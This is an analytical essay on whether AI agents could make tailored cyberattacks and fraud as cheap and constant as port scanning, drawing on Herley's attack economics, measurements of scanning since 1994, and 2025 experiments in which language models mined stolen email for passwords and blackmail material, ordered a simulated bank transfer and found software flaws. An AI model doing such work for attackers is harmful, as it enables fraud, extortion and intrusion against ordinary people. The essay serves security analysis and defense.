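# Will AI agents turn rare, tailored attacks into constant background attack traffic?

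## Two kinds of attack, and how to tell when one becomes the other

Attackers on the internet either tailor an attack to one victim or run software that makes the same attempt on everybody. A tailored attack can cost its victim millions, but it takes a person time to prepare, so most people and organizations never face one. Automated attempts are mostly crude, and they constantly reach anything with an internet address. Language models can now do some of the work that used to take a person's time, so tailored attacks might become as constant as the crude ones.

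Automated attacks reach a new server almost at once. The security company Sophos placed ten decoy servers around the world, and attackers hit the one in São Paulo 52 seconds after it went live (*Cybercriminals Attack Cloud Server Honeypot Within 52 Seconds*, 2019). Nobody had picked out that server, which was less than a minute old and held nothing worth stealing. *Have you SYN me?* (Griffioen, Koursiounis and colleagues, 2024), a study of ten years of internet scanning, likewise reports that the first unsolicited traffic arrives within seconds.

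The other kind of attack is tailored to one target. In early 2024 a finance employee in Hong Kong joined a video call with what appeared to be the company's UK-based chief financial officer and several colleagues, but everyone else on the call was fake. According to Hong Kong Free Press (2024), police said the fraudsters had found video and audio of the real people on YouTube and used it to imitate their voices. Fifteen transfers moved about HK$200 million (US$26 million) before police received a report. Fortune (2024) named the victim as the design firm Arup. The fraudsters had to choose Arup, work out which employee could move money, collect recordings of the colleagues that employee would expect to see, and stage the meeting. Little of that work would have been useful against a second company. The FBI describes similar groundwork in business email compromise, a fraud in which criminals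 pose as a supplier or an executive by email. Some of them use malware to read a company's real emails about invoices, then time a false payment request so that the accountant has no reason to question it.

The Hong Kong fraud was a tailored attack, which needs separate work for each victim, so its cost rises in step with the number of victims. The probing of new servers is a scalable attack, whose total cost rises much more slowly than the number of targets. The distinction goes back to the security researcher Cormac Herley. *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale* (2014) counts spam-borne phishing and viruses as scalable, and anything that takes effort for each target as non-scalable, including "spear-phishing" messages that draw on knowledge of the recipient. Herley also noted that most types of attack are not scalable, but each of these is rare, so most of the attacks people see belong to the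 few types that are scalable.

Port scanning is the simplest of those few. It means probing many addresses to learn which services respond, usually in preparation for a break-in. Worms, which are malicious programs that copy themselves from one machine to the next without human help, go further. Social engineering, which means deceiving people to get into systems or obtain money, has been scalable only in its simplest forms, such as mass mailings, because a person has had to answer each victim who writes back.

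Much of the work that a tailored attack requires for each victim is studying that victim and adapting to what is found. Ordinary attack software does little of this. It runs a fixed routine and moves on if the routine fails. An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, which pursues a goal over many steps and reacts to what it finds. Agents might therefore turn tailored attacks into constant background traffic, which faster scanners and bigger mailing lists could not do.

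### Four steps, and the one that takes a person

An attack made for money has four steps: choosing a target, reaching it, breaking in or persuading the victim, and cashing out (turning stolen access or a successful deception into money the attacker can keep). Herley lists three tasks (deciding whom to attack, attacking successfully, and monetizing the result), but separating reaching a target from breaking in is useful because their costs can differ enormously. Emailing a finance officer costs almost nothing, but getting that officer to send HK$200 million took a staged meeting.

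If a person has to do even one of the four steps afresh for each victim, the whole attack stays tailored. Suppose a fraudster's software mails a million people, a hundred reply, and each reply takes ten hours of correspondence before any money moves. The mailing takes almost no work, but the correspondence takes 1,000 hours. Mailing two million people brings two hundred replies and 2,000 hours of work. Automating the early steps has cut the labor to under four seconds per person mailed, but because the labor still grows in proportion to the number of victims, the fraudster will run out of hours long before running out of addresses. Herley gives the real example of the advance-fee or "Nigerian prince" scam, which starts with scalable spam and continues with manipulation by hand.

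The bottleneck can also come at the last step of an attack. Herley notes that stealing bank passwords scales well, but banks can reverse most transfers once they discover a fraud. The thief therefore needs money mules, who accept a reversible transfer and send the money on irreversibly. Each mule can be used only once or twice, so on his account the supply of mules, rather than passwords, limits the size of the business.

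A worm has no such step. It takes addresses as they come and uses the same stored routine to reach and enter each machine, so no machine needs skilled attention. The attacker can even cash out in bulk. Herley cites a market that paid roughly $100 to $180 per thousand infected machines, less than twenty cents each. At that price, an attacker could not afford a minute of skilled attention per machine.

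### Three tests for background attack traffic

Background attack traffic means attack attempts that reach ordinary targets all the time, whatever their value and whoever happens to be running a campaign. The tests below are a working definition adopted here, not a standard from the literature. An attack has to pass all of them:

1. Trying one more target costs the attacker almost nothing.
2. Ordinary targets get hit regardless of what they are worth.
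3. The traffic continues when any one operator stops.

The first test uses marginal cost, which is what the attacker pays to try one more target, excluding setup costs. Suppose that preparing an attack costs $10,000 and each attempt then uses a cent of computing. Going from 1,000 targets to 100,000 raises the total bill from $10,010 to $11,000. If each attempt instead takes $50 of somebody's time, the same expansion raises the bill from $60,000 to just over $5 million. Both bills grow by a fixed amount per target, but that amount is 5,000 times larger in the second case.

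An AI agent that studies each victim separately is still carrying out a tailored attack by the strict definition, because its computing bill rises with every target. But if that work becomes cheap enough, the attack will behave like a scalable one, and in this sense one kind could become the other. How cheap it must be depends on the average yield per target, including the targets that yield nothing. The cost never quite reaches zero. Herley argues that a truly free attack would hit every target continuously, and that the amount of spam we see would then be surprisingly small.

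A honeypot, a decoy system that defenders set up to observe attacks, is the easiest way to see whether attackers care about a target's value. It is worth nothing to a thief, so whoever attacks it either did not check its value or did not care. The University of Dhaka switched one on and recorded the first attack within an hour. Over twelve days, 4,262 addresses attacked it 63,247 times, according to *What we learned from 63,000 attacks in 12 days* (2026), published by APNIC, the registry that allocates internet addresses in the Asia-Pacific region. Attackers can ignore value and still select for vulnerability. A worm that can infect only one brand of camera does this if it tries every such camera it can find. Software that automatically attacks every bank with more than a billion dollars in deposits, by contrast, selects its targets by value.

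Traffic can outlast its operators in two ways. First, infected machines can keep producing it by themselves. Mirai, malware that appeared in 2016 and took over hundreds of thousands of household devices, made each infected device scan the whole internet for others to infect, as Griffioen and colleagues describe. Second, many unrelated operators can run the same kind of attack, so any one of them can leave without much effect on the total. Mirai now illustrates this too. In June 2026, a decoy run by a contributor to the SANS Internet Storm Center, a volunteer network that monitors attacks, was still receiving attacks from campaigns built on Mirai's descendants. The traffic as a whole has to persist, but single campaigns may be short-lived. Griffioen and colleagues found that scanning for a newly announced flaw surges and then dies down within weeks, while the total across all campaigns has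 kept growing.

Open-weight models are relevant to this last test because anyone can download and run them, and no provider can monitor their use or cut it off. A thousand attackers with their own copies could not all lose access overnight, as they could if they rented the model from one company.

One step of an attack can pass the tests for background traffic while the attack as a whole fails them. Spam offering a prince's fortune reaches everyone, but only a few people get the long correspondence that follows. Intrusion shows a similar gap. OffSeq's *Mirage field report* covers 27 days of traffic to a security company's decoys in the summer of 2026. The decoys logged about 5.4 million events that matched a known vulnerability, but only 3,572 of them, roughly one in 1,500, carried a working attempt to exploit one. Nearly all the rest were reconnaissance. Even so, 3,572 attempts come to about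 130 a day against machines with nothing on them, so a little of the exploitation is already background traffic. Those attempts relied on web vulnerabilities dating from 2017 to 2024, as one would expect from fixed routines, and OffSeq found only one human in all the traffic.

### Why more attacks, or AI in them, do not settle the matter

Criminals can carry out more tailored attacks by working harder or hiring. A US jury convicted members of an email-fraud ring that, BusinessDay reports, operated in 47 US states and at least 19 countries. The ring broke into mail accounts, followed the conversations and sent payment requests that fitted them. One company transferred $2.7 million. The ring had to follow each victim's correspondence separately until the right moment, so reaching twice as many victims would have taken about twice as much of this work.

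Forced labor takes the same method further. In National Review's *DOJ Charges Two Chinese Nationals in Overseas Cryptocurrency Scam*, a US prosecutor describes workers whom recruiters lured to a compound in Cambodia. Their captors allegedly ordered them to pose as American banks and the New York police. Such an operation can reach many ordinary people, and others may well replace it if it closes. But it fails the cost test for background traffic, because each additional victim still takes hours of work, even though coercion may make those hours much cheaper.

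The use of AI is no better as a sign, because attackers may use it in only one of the four steps. ABC News' *3 charged in scheme to use AI to impersonate CEOs and attorneys* (2026) reports that US prosecutors announced charges in November 2026 against three people over a scheme that used AI to impersonate executives and attorneys and took about $129 million. Heaton's *A fake CEO, then a fake lawyer* (2026) describes the alleged method, in which a supposed chief executive telephoned an employee about a confidential deal and a supposed lawyer then provided the bank details. The reported losses include nearly $5 million from a Missouri hospital system and about $11.5 million from a British technology company. No court has convicted the three on these charges, and lawyers for one of them deny the accusations. If the account is right, AI supplied the voices, but people still had to find a company,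 an executive worth imitating and a plausible deal for each victim, as in the Hong Kong fraud, which used less advanced tools.

Intrusions with AI agents come closer to background traffic. GreyNoise, a security company that runs a worldwide network of decoys, has described two such campaigns in 2026. *99 IPs but a C2 ain't one* covers one in which an attacker, apparently combining agents with manual work, compromised at least 22 organizations. In the other, GreyNoise traced victims in 48 countries, including an American high school, to a single AI-assisted adversary. A high school is a very ordinary target, and the marginal cost of attacking it may have been very low. But each campaign had one operator, whose arrest could have ended it. These attacks would count as background traffic only if many others were doing the same, so that the high school could expect the next attempt from someone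 else.

Official forecasts also leave the matter open. In 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) judged that AI would almost certainly make "elements of" intrusions more effective, and so increase the frequency and intensity of threats. Its paper *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) expects attackers to gain speed, scale and efficiency while their goals stay much the same. By December the agency had gone further, in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). Greater capability could lead to either outcome. If agents take over three of the four steps, the same number of criminals will attack more victims, but the remaining step will still limit how many. That limit disappears if agents take over the fourth step too.

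### The question in its exact form

The difference matters because most people's safety depends on no attacker choosing them. Herley pointed out that even if two billion internet users faced two million attackers, there would be a thousand users for every attacker. On this view, most assets escape harm because no one targets them, however weak their protection. A small firm can therefore sensibly neglect many tailored attacks, but not background traffic, which reaches it whether or not anyone knows the firm exists.

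For intrusion, social engineering and fraud separately, the question is which of the four steps now pass all three tests, and whether any attack passes them at every step. If one does, the next question is which defenses still work for targets that can no longer count on being overlooked.

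## Why tailored attacks have been rare, and what falling costs change

Most people neglect basic security and still get through the year unharmed. In *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, Herley took this as evidence against the common assumption that a defender must block every attack because an attacker will keep trying until one works. If that were true for everybody, everybody would be hacked every day. Users far outnumber attackers, so most people cannot have a persistent attacker of their own. But one spammer can reach millions of people, so users are protected by what each attempt costs and how seldom it pays, not by their numbers alone.

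### An attack has to pay on average

For an attacker who wants money, Herley's starting condition is

E{G} − C > 0

Here C is the cost of an attack, including finding the victim and turning access into money, and E{G} is the average gain over all attempts, including failures. An attack that costs $50 per attempt and brings in $1,000 when it works loses money if it works only once in thirty attempts.

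An attack is scalable if doubling the number of targets raises its total cost by far less than double, and tailored if its total cost grows in proportion to the number of targets. A spammer can tolerate a very high failure rate because each extra target adds little cost, while a tailored attacker bears the full cost of every failed attempt.

Herley argued in *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (2010) that an attacker who spends effort on each person reaches far fewer people than a spammer, and so has to pick people worth more than average. This works only if value is visible and concentrated in a few people. Wealth is concentrated enough, since by the paper's figure fewer than 2% of people in the US have above-average wealth. An attacker who picks targets by wealth therefore ignores nearly everyone.

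*Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (Florêncio and Herley, 2011) gives a more everyday example. An attacker who knows the name of someone's dog may occasionally get into that person's bank account, but finding out the names of a million people's dogs would cost far more than the information is worth.

### Finding the few who would pay

A target is viable if an attack on it would succeed and bring in more than the attack costs. Attackers cannot see directly which targets are viable, so they have to guess from signs such as a person's job, address or employer, and they lose money when they guess wrong.

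Let d be the fraction of the population that is viable, and let T be the success rate the attacker needs to make a profit. By Bayes' theorem, when viable targets are rare, the chance that a person showing a given sign is viable is roughly

P(viable | sign) ≈ d × P(sign | viable) / P(sign | not viable)

The attack is worth making only if this chance is at least T. Rearranging gives Herley's targeting condition:

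P(sign | viable) / P(sign | not viable) ≥ T/d

The sign has to be T/d times as common among viable targets as among everyone else. In Herley's example, 1 person in 10,000 is viable (d) and the attacker needs 1 attack in 20 to succeed (T), so the sign has to be (1/20) ÷ (1/10,000) = 500 times as common.

A sign has to be very selective to identify viable targets. Suppose a city of a million people contains 100 viable targets, and 50 of them show some sign. For 1 in 20 attacks on people with that sign to succeed, at most 950 of the other 999,900 residents can show it. Being well off or working in finance is far less selective than that. Herley makes a comparison with mammograms, which flag women with cancer only about 14.5 times as often as women without it, even after decades of research on very large numbers of patients.

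Attackers must also learn which signs to look for. They need many known victims to work out what those victims have in common, but when victims are rare, finding them requires already knowing this. Herley, in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* (2012), estimates that a highly accurate selection method might need hundreds of examples, and criminals have little reason to share theirs with competitors.

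### What happens when an attempt gets cheaper

The required success rate T depends on the cost of an attempt. If a successful attack brings in $1,000 and each attempt costs $50, the attacker breaks even at 1 success in 20, which is Herley's figure. If the cost falls tenfold to $5, 1 success in 200 is enough, and the factor T/d drops from 500 to 50. It drops to 5 at 50 cents and to 1 at 10 cents, when the attacker could try everyone at random without losing money.

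The number of people who become worth attacking depends on how well the signs separate viable targets from the rest. Herley models the signs as a single score that follows a bell curve in each group, with a higher average among viable targets. In the least accurate of the three versions, a randomly chosen viable person outscores a randomly chosen non-viable one 90% of the time. The table shows the results of that version for a population of 100 million, of whom 10,000 are viable, and an attacker who attacks everyone whose chance of being viable is at least T.

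| Cost per attempt | Success rate needed (T) | Factor (T/d) | People worth attacking | Viable people among them | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | 1 in 20 | 500 | about 700 | 54 | $19,000 |
| $5 | 1 in 200 | 50 | about 109,000 | 1,050 | $500,000 |
| $0.50 | 1 in 2,000 | 5 | about 3.6 million | 5,070 | $3.2 million |
| $0.10 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 | about 18 million | 8,180 | $6.4 million |

If each attempt costs $50, an attacker can make about $19,000 in profit from a population of 100 million people. More than 99% of viable targets are never attacked, although each would hand over $1,000 if someone tried. If the cost falls tenfold, the number of people worth attacking rises more than 150-fold. If it falls a hundredfold, the number rises about 5,000-fold, and most of the people attacked are not viable targets but still have to deal with the attempts.

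The dollar amounts are invented, and a different score would change the counts but not the direction. The table also understates the effect, partly because it holds the number of viable targets fixed. Someone with $40 to steal is not a viable target at $50 per attempt but may become one at $5. The table also leaves out the risk of running out of money before the first success. Herley considers an attacker with $10,000 who pays $20 per attempt and succeeds, on average, once in 1,000 tries. That attacker has about a 60% chance of running out of money before finding a victim, so a cautious attacker stays away even if the attack would be profitable in the long run. At $2 per attempt, the same budget buys 5,000 tries, and the chance of finding no victim falls below 1%.

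Cheap attempts also weaken the reason for choosing targets. Herley assumes that looking up the signs costs little compared with the attack itself, which stops being true when the attack costs a few cents. At five cents an attempt, attacking all 100 million people would earn $5 million in this example. Using free scores to choose targets would raise that to about $7.5 million, so if gathering the signs costs more than 2.5 cents per person, the attacker earns more by skipping the research and attacking everyone. The attack would then meet the second test for background traffic, that ordinary targets get hit whatever they are worth.

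All of this requires the whole cost of an attempt to fall. Suppose an AI agent can take over work that accounts for $45 of the $50. If it does that work for a hundredth of the price, an attempt still costs $5.45, because the other $5 is unchanged. That is about a ninth of the original cost, and an even cheaper agent could not bring it below $5.

### Why scammers tell implausible stories

Advance-fee scammers have long behaved as though their labor were the scarce resource. They write to strangers about stolen millions and corrupt officials, and they usually say they are in Nigeria, even though many people associate that country with this fraud and a story set in Switzerland would surely fool more of them. In a web catalog of scam emails that Herley examined, 51% named Nigeria as the source of the money and another 34% named some other West African country.

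Herley argues that scammers tell an absurd story because everyone who replies takes up hours of correspondence. They lose money on people who believe the story for a while but back out before paying. An absurd story puts those people off at the start, and the people who still reply are the most gullible, whom the scammer could not pick out by observation. Herley expects that a more believable email would attract more replies and more people who eventually pay, but leave less profit.

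Some invented numbers show how this depends on the price of labor. Suppose an absurd story brings 100 replies and 10 payments of $2,000, while a plausible one brings 1,000 replies and 20 payments of the same size. If each correspondence takes $100 of labor, the absurd story earns $10,000 and the plausible one loses $60,000. If an AI agent can handle each correspondence for $1, the absurd story earns $19,900 and the plausible one $39,000. The scammer now makes more with the plausible story, and people who were too skeptical to answer the absurd one become worth corresponding with.

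Herley inferred the motive from the emails and the arithmetic, without evidence from scammers. But his explanation predicts that openly ridiculous scams will become less common if agents take over the correspondence.

### What fully automated persuasion used to earn

Mass spam shows how people respond to messages that aren't tailored to them. Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues (2008), in *Spamalytics*, measured this from inside Storm, a network of infected computers that criminals used to send spam. The researchers added eight machines to the network to relay instructions to the computers that sent the spam. They changed the links in those instructions so that anyone who clicked reached a harmless copy of the advertised site. Over 26 days, they tracked almost 350 million emails advertising an online pharmacy. Roughly 10,500 people visited the site, and 28 of them tried to buy something.

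That is about one sale per 12.5 million emails. The purchases would have totaled $2,731.88, less than a thousandth of a cent per email. Kanich and colleagues estimated that they had seen about 1.5% of Storm's activity, which would put the pharmacy campaign's full revenue at around $7,000 a day. They cited reports that spam delivery sold for a little under $80 per million emails. At that market price, sending the 350 million emails would have cost more than $25,000, about ten times the revenue they would have produced. The researchers suspected that the campaign survived because Storm's operators were sending the spam for themselves.

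Emails that asked less of recipients got a higher response rate. In two other campaigns, totaling roughly 120 million emails, the link led to a program that would normally have infected the recipient's computer. The researchers had replaced it with a harmless one, which ran on 541 machines, about 1 for every 220,000 emails.

Kanich and colleagues warned strongly against applying their rates elsewhere, and selling pills is not the same as stealing money. Their figures still help show how far apart generic and tailored attacks have been. A spammer who earns less than a thousandth of a cent per message cannot pay for any tailoring. An AI agent that spent ten cents on each person and made $100 per sale would have to succeed once in 1,000 tries to break even, about 12,500 times as often as Storm did. Tailored messages therefore have to work much better than generic ones, even if computing is cheap.

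### The 2025 experiments

Carlini, Nasr and colleagues applied similar reasoning to language models in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (2025). They model an attack's value as the profit per victim times the number of victims, minus the cost of finding a weakness and building the attack. Human attackers have had to choose between putting a lot of effort into one rich target and attacking millions of people in the same way. The researchers argue that language models allow both, because the models can read whatever they find on a victim's machine and adapt to it. They ran experiments to find out whether the models of the day could do this and what it cost.

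Several of the experiments tested whether a model could find valuable information in stolen data. The researchers used half a million emails from 150 employees of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001. A conventional search tool found slightly more than 300 passwords for $1.50, with just under 70% of its hits correct. Language models found over 600, with more than 95% correct, for $60 to $100. When asked to describe everyone each employee wrote to, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from the AI company Anthropic, correctly identified that one man was having an affair with a coworker, which no keyword search would have found. An attacker could use that information for blackmail, but processing all the emails this way would have cost several thousand dollars, or at least $20 per mailbox.

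Searching images gave a poorer return. A model checked a million random images from the web at about a cent each, or $10,000 in total, and found 12 that contained sensitive financial information.

Human attackers seldom study a program with a few hundred users, because finding a flaw in it takes nearly as much work as finding one in a popular program and exposes far fewer victims. Variety among programs therefore helps protect people. In one of Herley's examples, splitting the same number of viable targets among 20 kinds of attack cuts the number of victims 17-fold, because each kind then has too few targets to be worth pursuing closely. Carlini and colleagues tested little-used software in another experiment, giving Claude 3.7 Sonnet the code of 200 browser extensions, each with fewer than 1,000 users. The model, which cost $270 to run, reported flaws in 54, and the researchers confirmed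 19 by hand, three of them of high severity.

The researchers also tested whether a model could act inside a victim's accounts. In a simulated break-in at a bank's website, Claude 3.7 Sonnet ordered a $500 transfer in 18 clicks and form entries, at a cost of about $3. The real site would have stopped the transfer, because the bank asks customers to confirm payments to new recipients. On web servers, the same model adapted one attack to five different kinds of software, and its only failure was not restarting one of them.

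Carlini and colleagues concluded that such attacks were technically possible but probably too expensive to be profitable "for now". They thought attackers were highly unlikely to profit from the browser extension flaws, because each serious flaw cost $90 in model fees to find and had fewer than 1,000 potential victims. Even companies with millions of users paid an average of only $501 for a report of the same class of flaw.

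In that experiment, people had to check all 54 reports, which may have cost more than the model's fees. If each check took a specialist half an hour at $50 an hour, checking cost $1,350, five times the model's fees. Cheaper models would not reduce that cost. It disappears only when models can check the reports themselves, which the paper predicted would happen.

### Do the attacks pay at 2026 prices?

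The paper supported its "for now" by saying that the price of a given level of performance had fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 "over the past three years". This misstates its source. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, looked at three years of data and found that the price fell by a factor of 9 to 900 *per year*, depending on the task. The fastest declines were also the most recent, and Epoch AI doubted that they would last.

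Later estimates are lower. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) puts the fall at very roughly a factor of 5 to 10 a year and describes the earlier range as weak evidence, partly because it left out models that reason at length before answering. In one comparison, a similar score on a difficult mathematics test cost about a third as much in December 2025 as in April. *The Price of Progress* (2025) also estimates a factor of 5 to 10 a year for a fixed level of performance.

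The price of a token, the unit of text that providers charge for, has fallen more slowly than that. In *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, Du (2026) finds that it halves every 1.10 years for the cheapest class of models and every 1.55 years for the middle class. Both kinds of estimate can be right because the models in each class also improve, so an attacker who needs only the ability of a 2025 model can move to a cheaper class.

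Nineteen months passed between the experiments' publication in May 2025 and December 2026. At 5 to 10 times a year, costs should have fallen by a factor of about 13 to 38:

| Experiment | Model cost in 2025 | Estimated cost in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Checking 200 browser extensions | $270 | $7 to $21 |
| Searching one mailbox for secrets | $20 or more | from $0.50 to $1.60 |
| Ordering one bank transfer | $3 | $0.08 to $0.23 |

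These figures are extrapolations and may be too low. Epoch AI points out that small models trained to imitate larger ones tend to do disproportionately well on benchmarks, so the cost of real work may have fallen more slowly than the cost of reaching a given benchmark score.

The success rate an attack needs to break even falls with its cost. An attempt to steal $500 that costs $3 has to work once in about 170 tries. At the estimated 2026 prices, it would have to work only once in roughly 2,000 to 6,000 tries. So model fees probably no longer make these attacks too expensive, at least where a 2025 model was good enough to do the work. The attacks may still not make money, because Carlini and colleagues measured costs but not income, and their experiments don't show how many people would give in to blackmail over a secret in their email. Lower fees also don't help an attacker if the bank blocks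 every fraudulent transfer.

*The Price of Progress* finds that running the most advanced models has become more expensive, even as older abilities have become cheap. If these trends continue, a new kind of tailored attack that needs the best available model would at first be expensive and suited to rich targets. A year or two later, it might be cheap enough to try on ordinary people.

### Attackers who do not want money, and attackers with rivals

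Herley limits the argument to attackers who want money. Attackers with other motives can succeed without making any. He mentions a journalist whose attackers spent several hours getting into his Twitter and iTunes accounts and then wiped several of his devices. The journalist suffered no direct financial loss and the attackers apparently earned nothing, so the attack would not have happened if the profit condition applied to every attacker.

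Falling costs affect these attackers differently. A government that spies on dissidents has a budget and a list of people it cares about. If attempts become ten times cheaper, it can work further down the list, but it still chooses its targets by their value, so its attacks fail the second test for background traffic. Carlini and colleagues expected language models of the time to add little for states, which already had the resources they needed. A vandal will settle for any website that breaks, so nearly every vulnerable site is a viable target and there is little need to search for rare victims. Cheap agents could therefore turn vandalism into background traffic even if they never made tailored fraud profitable.

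Attackers who do want money also have rivals. The table of costs above assumes that only one attacker gets cheaper tools, but in practice everyone gets them. Herley notes that an attack on millions of people is hard to hide, so it draws competitors and provokes better defenses. A script that finds dozens of victims one day may not find dozens more the next. If rivals have already robbed or alerted nine out of ten viable targets, d falls tenfold. A tenfold fall in costs then leaves T/d at its original 500, and a newcomer has to be as selective as before.

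This limits what each attacker earns, but it does not protect the targets. As long as an attack is profitable, more attackers will join in, until together they spend about as much as they steal. If attackers can steal $1 million a year from a group of people, that sum can pay for 20,000 attempts at $50 each, or 2 million at 50 cents. The group could face a hundred times as many attempts while losing no more money in total. The real increase would be smaller, because the $1 million also has to cover money mules and other expenses that do not fall with the price of a model.

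## How port scanning went from rare to constant

Port scanning has already gone from rare to constant, as tailored attacks might now, and researchers recorded the change as it happened. In 1994, the Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California received almost no scans. By 2025, an unused internet address in Japan was receiving an unsolicited packet, a small unit of data, about every 13 seconds. Easier scanning tools and self-spreading software drove the increase at different times. But break-ins do not seem to have grown nearly as fast as scans.

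### What a network telescope records

Most of the evidence comes from network telescopes, which are blocks of unused internet addresses. Their operators record whatever arrives and never reply. Nobody has a legitimate reason to contact these addresses, so the operators do not have to separate attacks from ordinary traffic.

Some of the traffic that reaches the telescope is not scanning. *Internet Background Radiation Revisited*, by Wustrow, Karir and colleagues, sorts the traffic by type of packet. A computer opens a connection to another by sending a short request, so a request to an unused address counts as a scan. Other packets are replies to requests the telescope never sent. They arrive because someone flooded a website with traffic under forged return addresses, and the website replied to those addresses. Most of the rest comes from misconfigured equipment.

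A network telescope detects broad scans quickly. *An Internet-Wide View of Internet-Wide Scanning* (Durumeric, Bailey and Halderman, 2014) used one with 5.5 million addresses, or 0.145% of the public address space, at Merit Network, a research network in Michigan. A scanner sending only ten probes a second to random addresses had a 99% chance of hitting the telescope within 311 seconds, or 3,110 probes.

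But a telescope never replies, so it records only the first request. It does not capture password guessing or break-ins on working servers, phishing emails, or fraudulent phone calls. An attacker who already knows which address to attack has no reason to send traffic to a telescope.

Some scanners also keep to parts of the internet where they expect to find something. *A Multi-Cloud View of Internet Background Radiation* (Kempen, Mok and colleagues, 2026) compared the traffic reaching 336 silent machines at five cloud providers in April 2025 with the traffic reaching two conventional telescopes, one in San Diego with over 10 million addresses and one in the Netherlands with about 65,000. Of 941,000 scanners, only 0.6% turned up in all three places. Size explains part of this, since 336 addresses will miss most scanners that probe only a small share of the internet. But nearly 7,000 scanners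 turned up only in the cloud. They mostly looked for secure websites, administration panels and mail servers, while scanners at the conventional telescopes favored Telnet, an old remote-login service still found on many household devices. Telescope counts are therefore a poor measure of selective scanning, though they measure indiscriminate scanning well.

### Berkeley, 1994 to 2006

The longest early record comes from the Berkeley laboratory's working network of about 131,000 addresses. *A Brief History of Scanning* (Allman, Paxson and Terrell, 2007) draws on logs of 23.4 billion incoming connections from June 1994 to December 2006. It analyzes every 30th day, a sample of 153 days and 794 million connections.

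The researchers needed a rule to distinguish scanners from the laboratory's legitimate visitors. They counted a remote machine as a scanner if it failed to connect to at least four combinations of address and port in a day, and if its failures covered at least twice as many combinations as its successes. Legitimate visitors rarely try that many combinations. Only 3% of the machines whose connections all succeeded tried more than three. The rule probably missed many scanners that tried only a few combinations, because 76% of the machines whose connections all failed tried three or fewer.

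The number of scans began to climb in earnest in 1998, but the number of scanners exceeded 30 a day only once before October 1999. In 2001, scans overtook legitimate connections, and from then on thousands of scanners probed the laboratory every day. Scanning declined after peaking in 2004 but still made up more than two-thirds of connection attempts in December 2006.

The number of scans multiplied about three years before the number of scanners did, which helps separate the effect of better software from that of more machines. The growth in 1998 came from a few machines with better software. Until that year, no scanner in the record sent more than one probe a second, presumably because simple programs waited for each attempt to finish before starting the next. Newer programs made many attempts at once, and the top speed then rose by about 170% a year. By early 2001, single machines were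 scanning one of the laboratory's two blocks of 65,536 addresses every day. In November 2004, one machine scanned a whole block in 18 seconds.

Scanning grew in 2001 because many new scanners appeared. The Code Red and Nimda worms made each infected machine search for others to infect, so scans no longer needed a person to start them. From that year on, the median scanner sent the laboratory about ten probes a day, while the busiest sent tens of thousands.

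With efficient tools, scanning met the first two tests for background traffic, because adding a target took almost no effort and a sweep covered every address regardless of its value. With worms, it also met the third, because the traffic no longer depended on particular operators. By these tests, scanning took little effort from about 1998 but became background traffic only in 2001.

Worm traffic can last for years. In February 2008, Wustrow and colleagues recorded a surge from Slammer, a 2003 worm, which they found puzzling. A newer worm, Conficker, appeared later that year. Scanning at their network telescope rose from 1.1 billion packets in one week of February 2008 to 9.5 billion in the matching week of 2009. Over that year, the share of traffic aimed at the port Conficker attacked rose from 7% to 71%. Durumeric and colleagues found that almost half of all scan traffic still targeted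 that port in January 2014, and that most of this traffic probably came from Conficker.

### ZMap, Masscan and the thirtyfold rise

In 2013 and 2014, two free programs, ZMap and Masscan, cut the time to scan the whole internet from months to minutes. Older scanners kept track of every probe they had sent, while these two mark each outgoing packet so they can recognize the reply without keeping a list.

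In late December 2013, a researcher revealed a hidden way into home routers from Linksys and other makers. Hardly anyone had scanned the port it used before then. After news sites covered the story on January 2, the port received an estimated 2 billion probes a day across the internet for the rest of the month. About 98% of those probes came from large scans run by only 22 machines, whereas constant scanning in 2001 had taken thousands of infected machines. Some of the 22 belonged to universities and security companies, but others were anonymous machines at hosting firms known for tolerating abuse.

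Griffioen and colleagues, most of them at Delft University of Technology, used a telescope of about 71,500 addresses to track scanning in the years that followed. They measured for one to two months each year. NICT, a Japanese government research institute, has a larger telescope of about 284,000 addresses and publishes yearly totals. The table compares the two records. The 2015 figure for Japan comes from the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *令和8年版 情報通信白書* (2026), the country's white paper on communications.

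| Year | Delft telescope: scan packets per day | Japanese telescope: packets per address per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 11 million | about 250,000 |
| 2017 | 45 million | 579,000 |
| 2018 | 133 million | 807,000 |
| 2020 | 283 million | 1.85 million |
| 2022 | 285 million | 1.83 million |
| 2023 | 402 million | 2.26 million |
| 2024 | 345 million | 2.43 million |
| 2025 | no figure | 2.50 million |

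Both records climb steeply until 2020 and more slowly afterwards. Delft's count grew about 26-fold in the first five years and by another fifth in the next four. The overall rise is thirtyfold at Delft but tenfold in Japan, probably because the two count different things. The Delft figures cover only connection requests and leave out two of the most heavily scanned ports, one of them Telnet's, which the network blocks. The Japanese figures include every packet.

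Merit's archive goes back further. *Merit Network Telescope* (Ismail, Hammad and colleagues, 2025) reports a slight upward trend in raw traffic from 2006 to 2024. But the early and late totals are not directly comparable, because Merit moved the telescope to a smaller block of addresses in 2018 and more than 28,000 hourly recordings are missing.

As probing took less effort, scanners became less selective about ports. In 2015, 83% of the sources at Delft tried only one port, but by 2022 that had fallen to 65%. Among scans that tried the standard web port, the share that also tried its usual alternative rose from 18% to 87% between 2015 and 2020. Moving a service to an unusual port therefore hides it much less than before. Griffioen and colleagues found practically no relation between how many services use a port and how many scans it receives. Scanners have little reason to skip rarely used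 ports when a failed probe wastes almost no effort.

Scanning is also erratic, even outside the brief surges that follow newly announced flaws. Activity at least doubled or halved from one week to the next in more than half of the address blocks that scans came from. A single week's measurement can therefore be badly misleading.

### Who sends the probes

A few sources send most of the traffic. *Analyzing Unsolicited Internet Traffic* (Ismail, Dyer and colleagues, 2026) examined 22 million packets recorded by Merit's network telescope over ten days in January 2025. Out of tens of thousands of sources, 392 addresses sent 81% of the packets.

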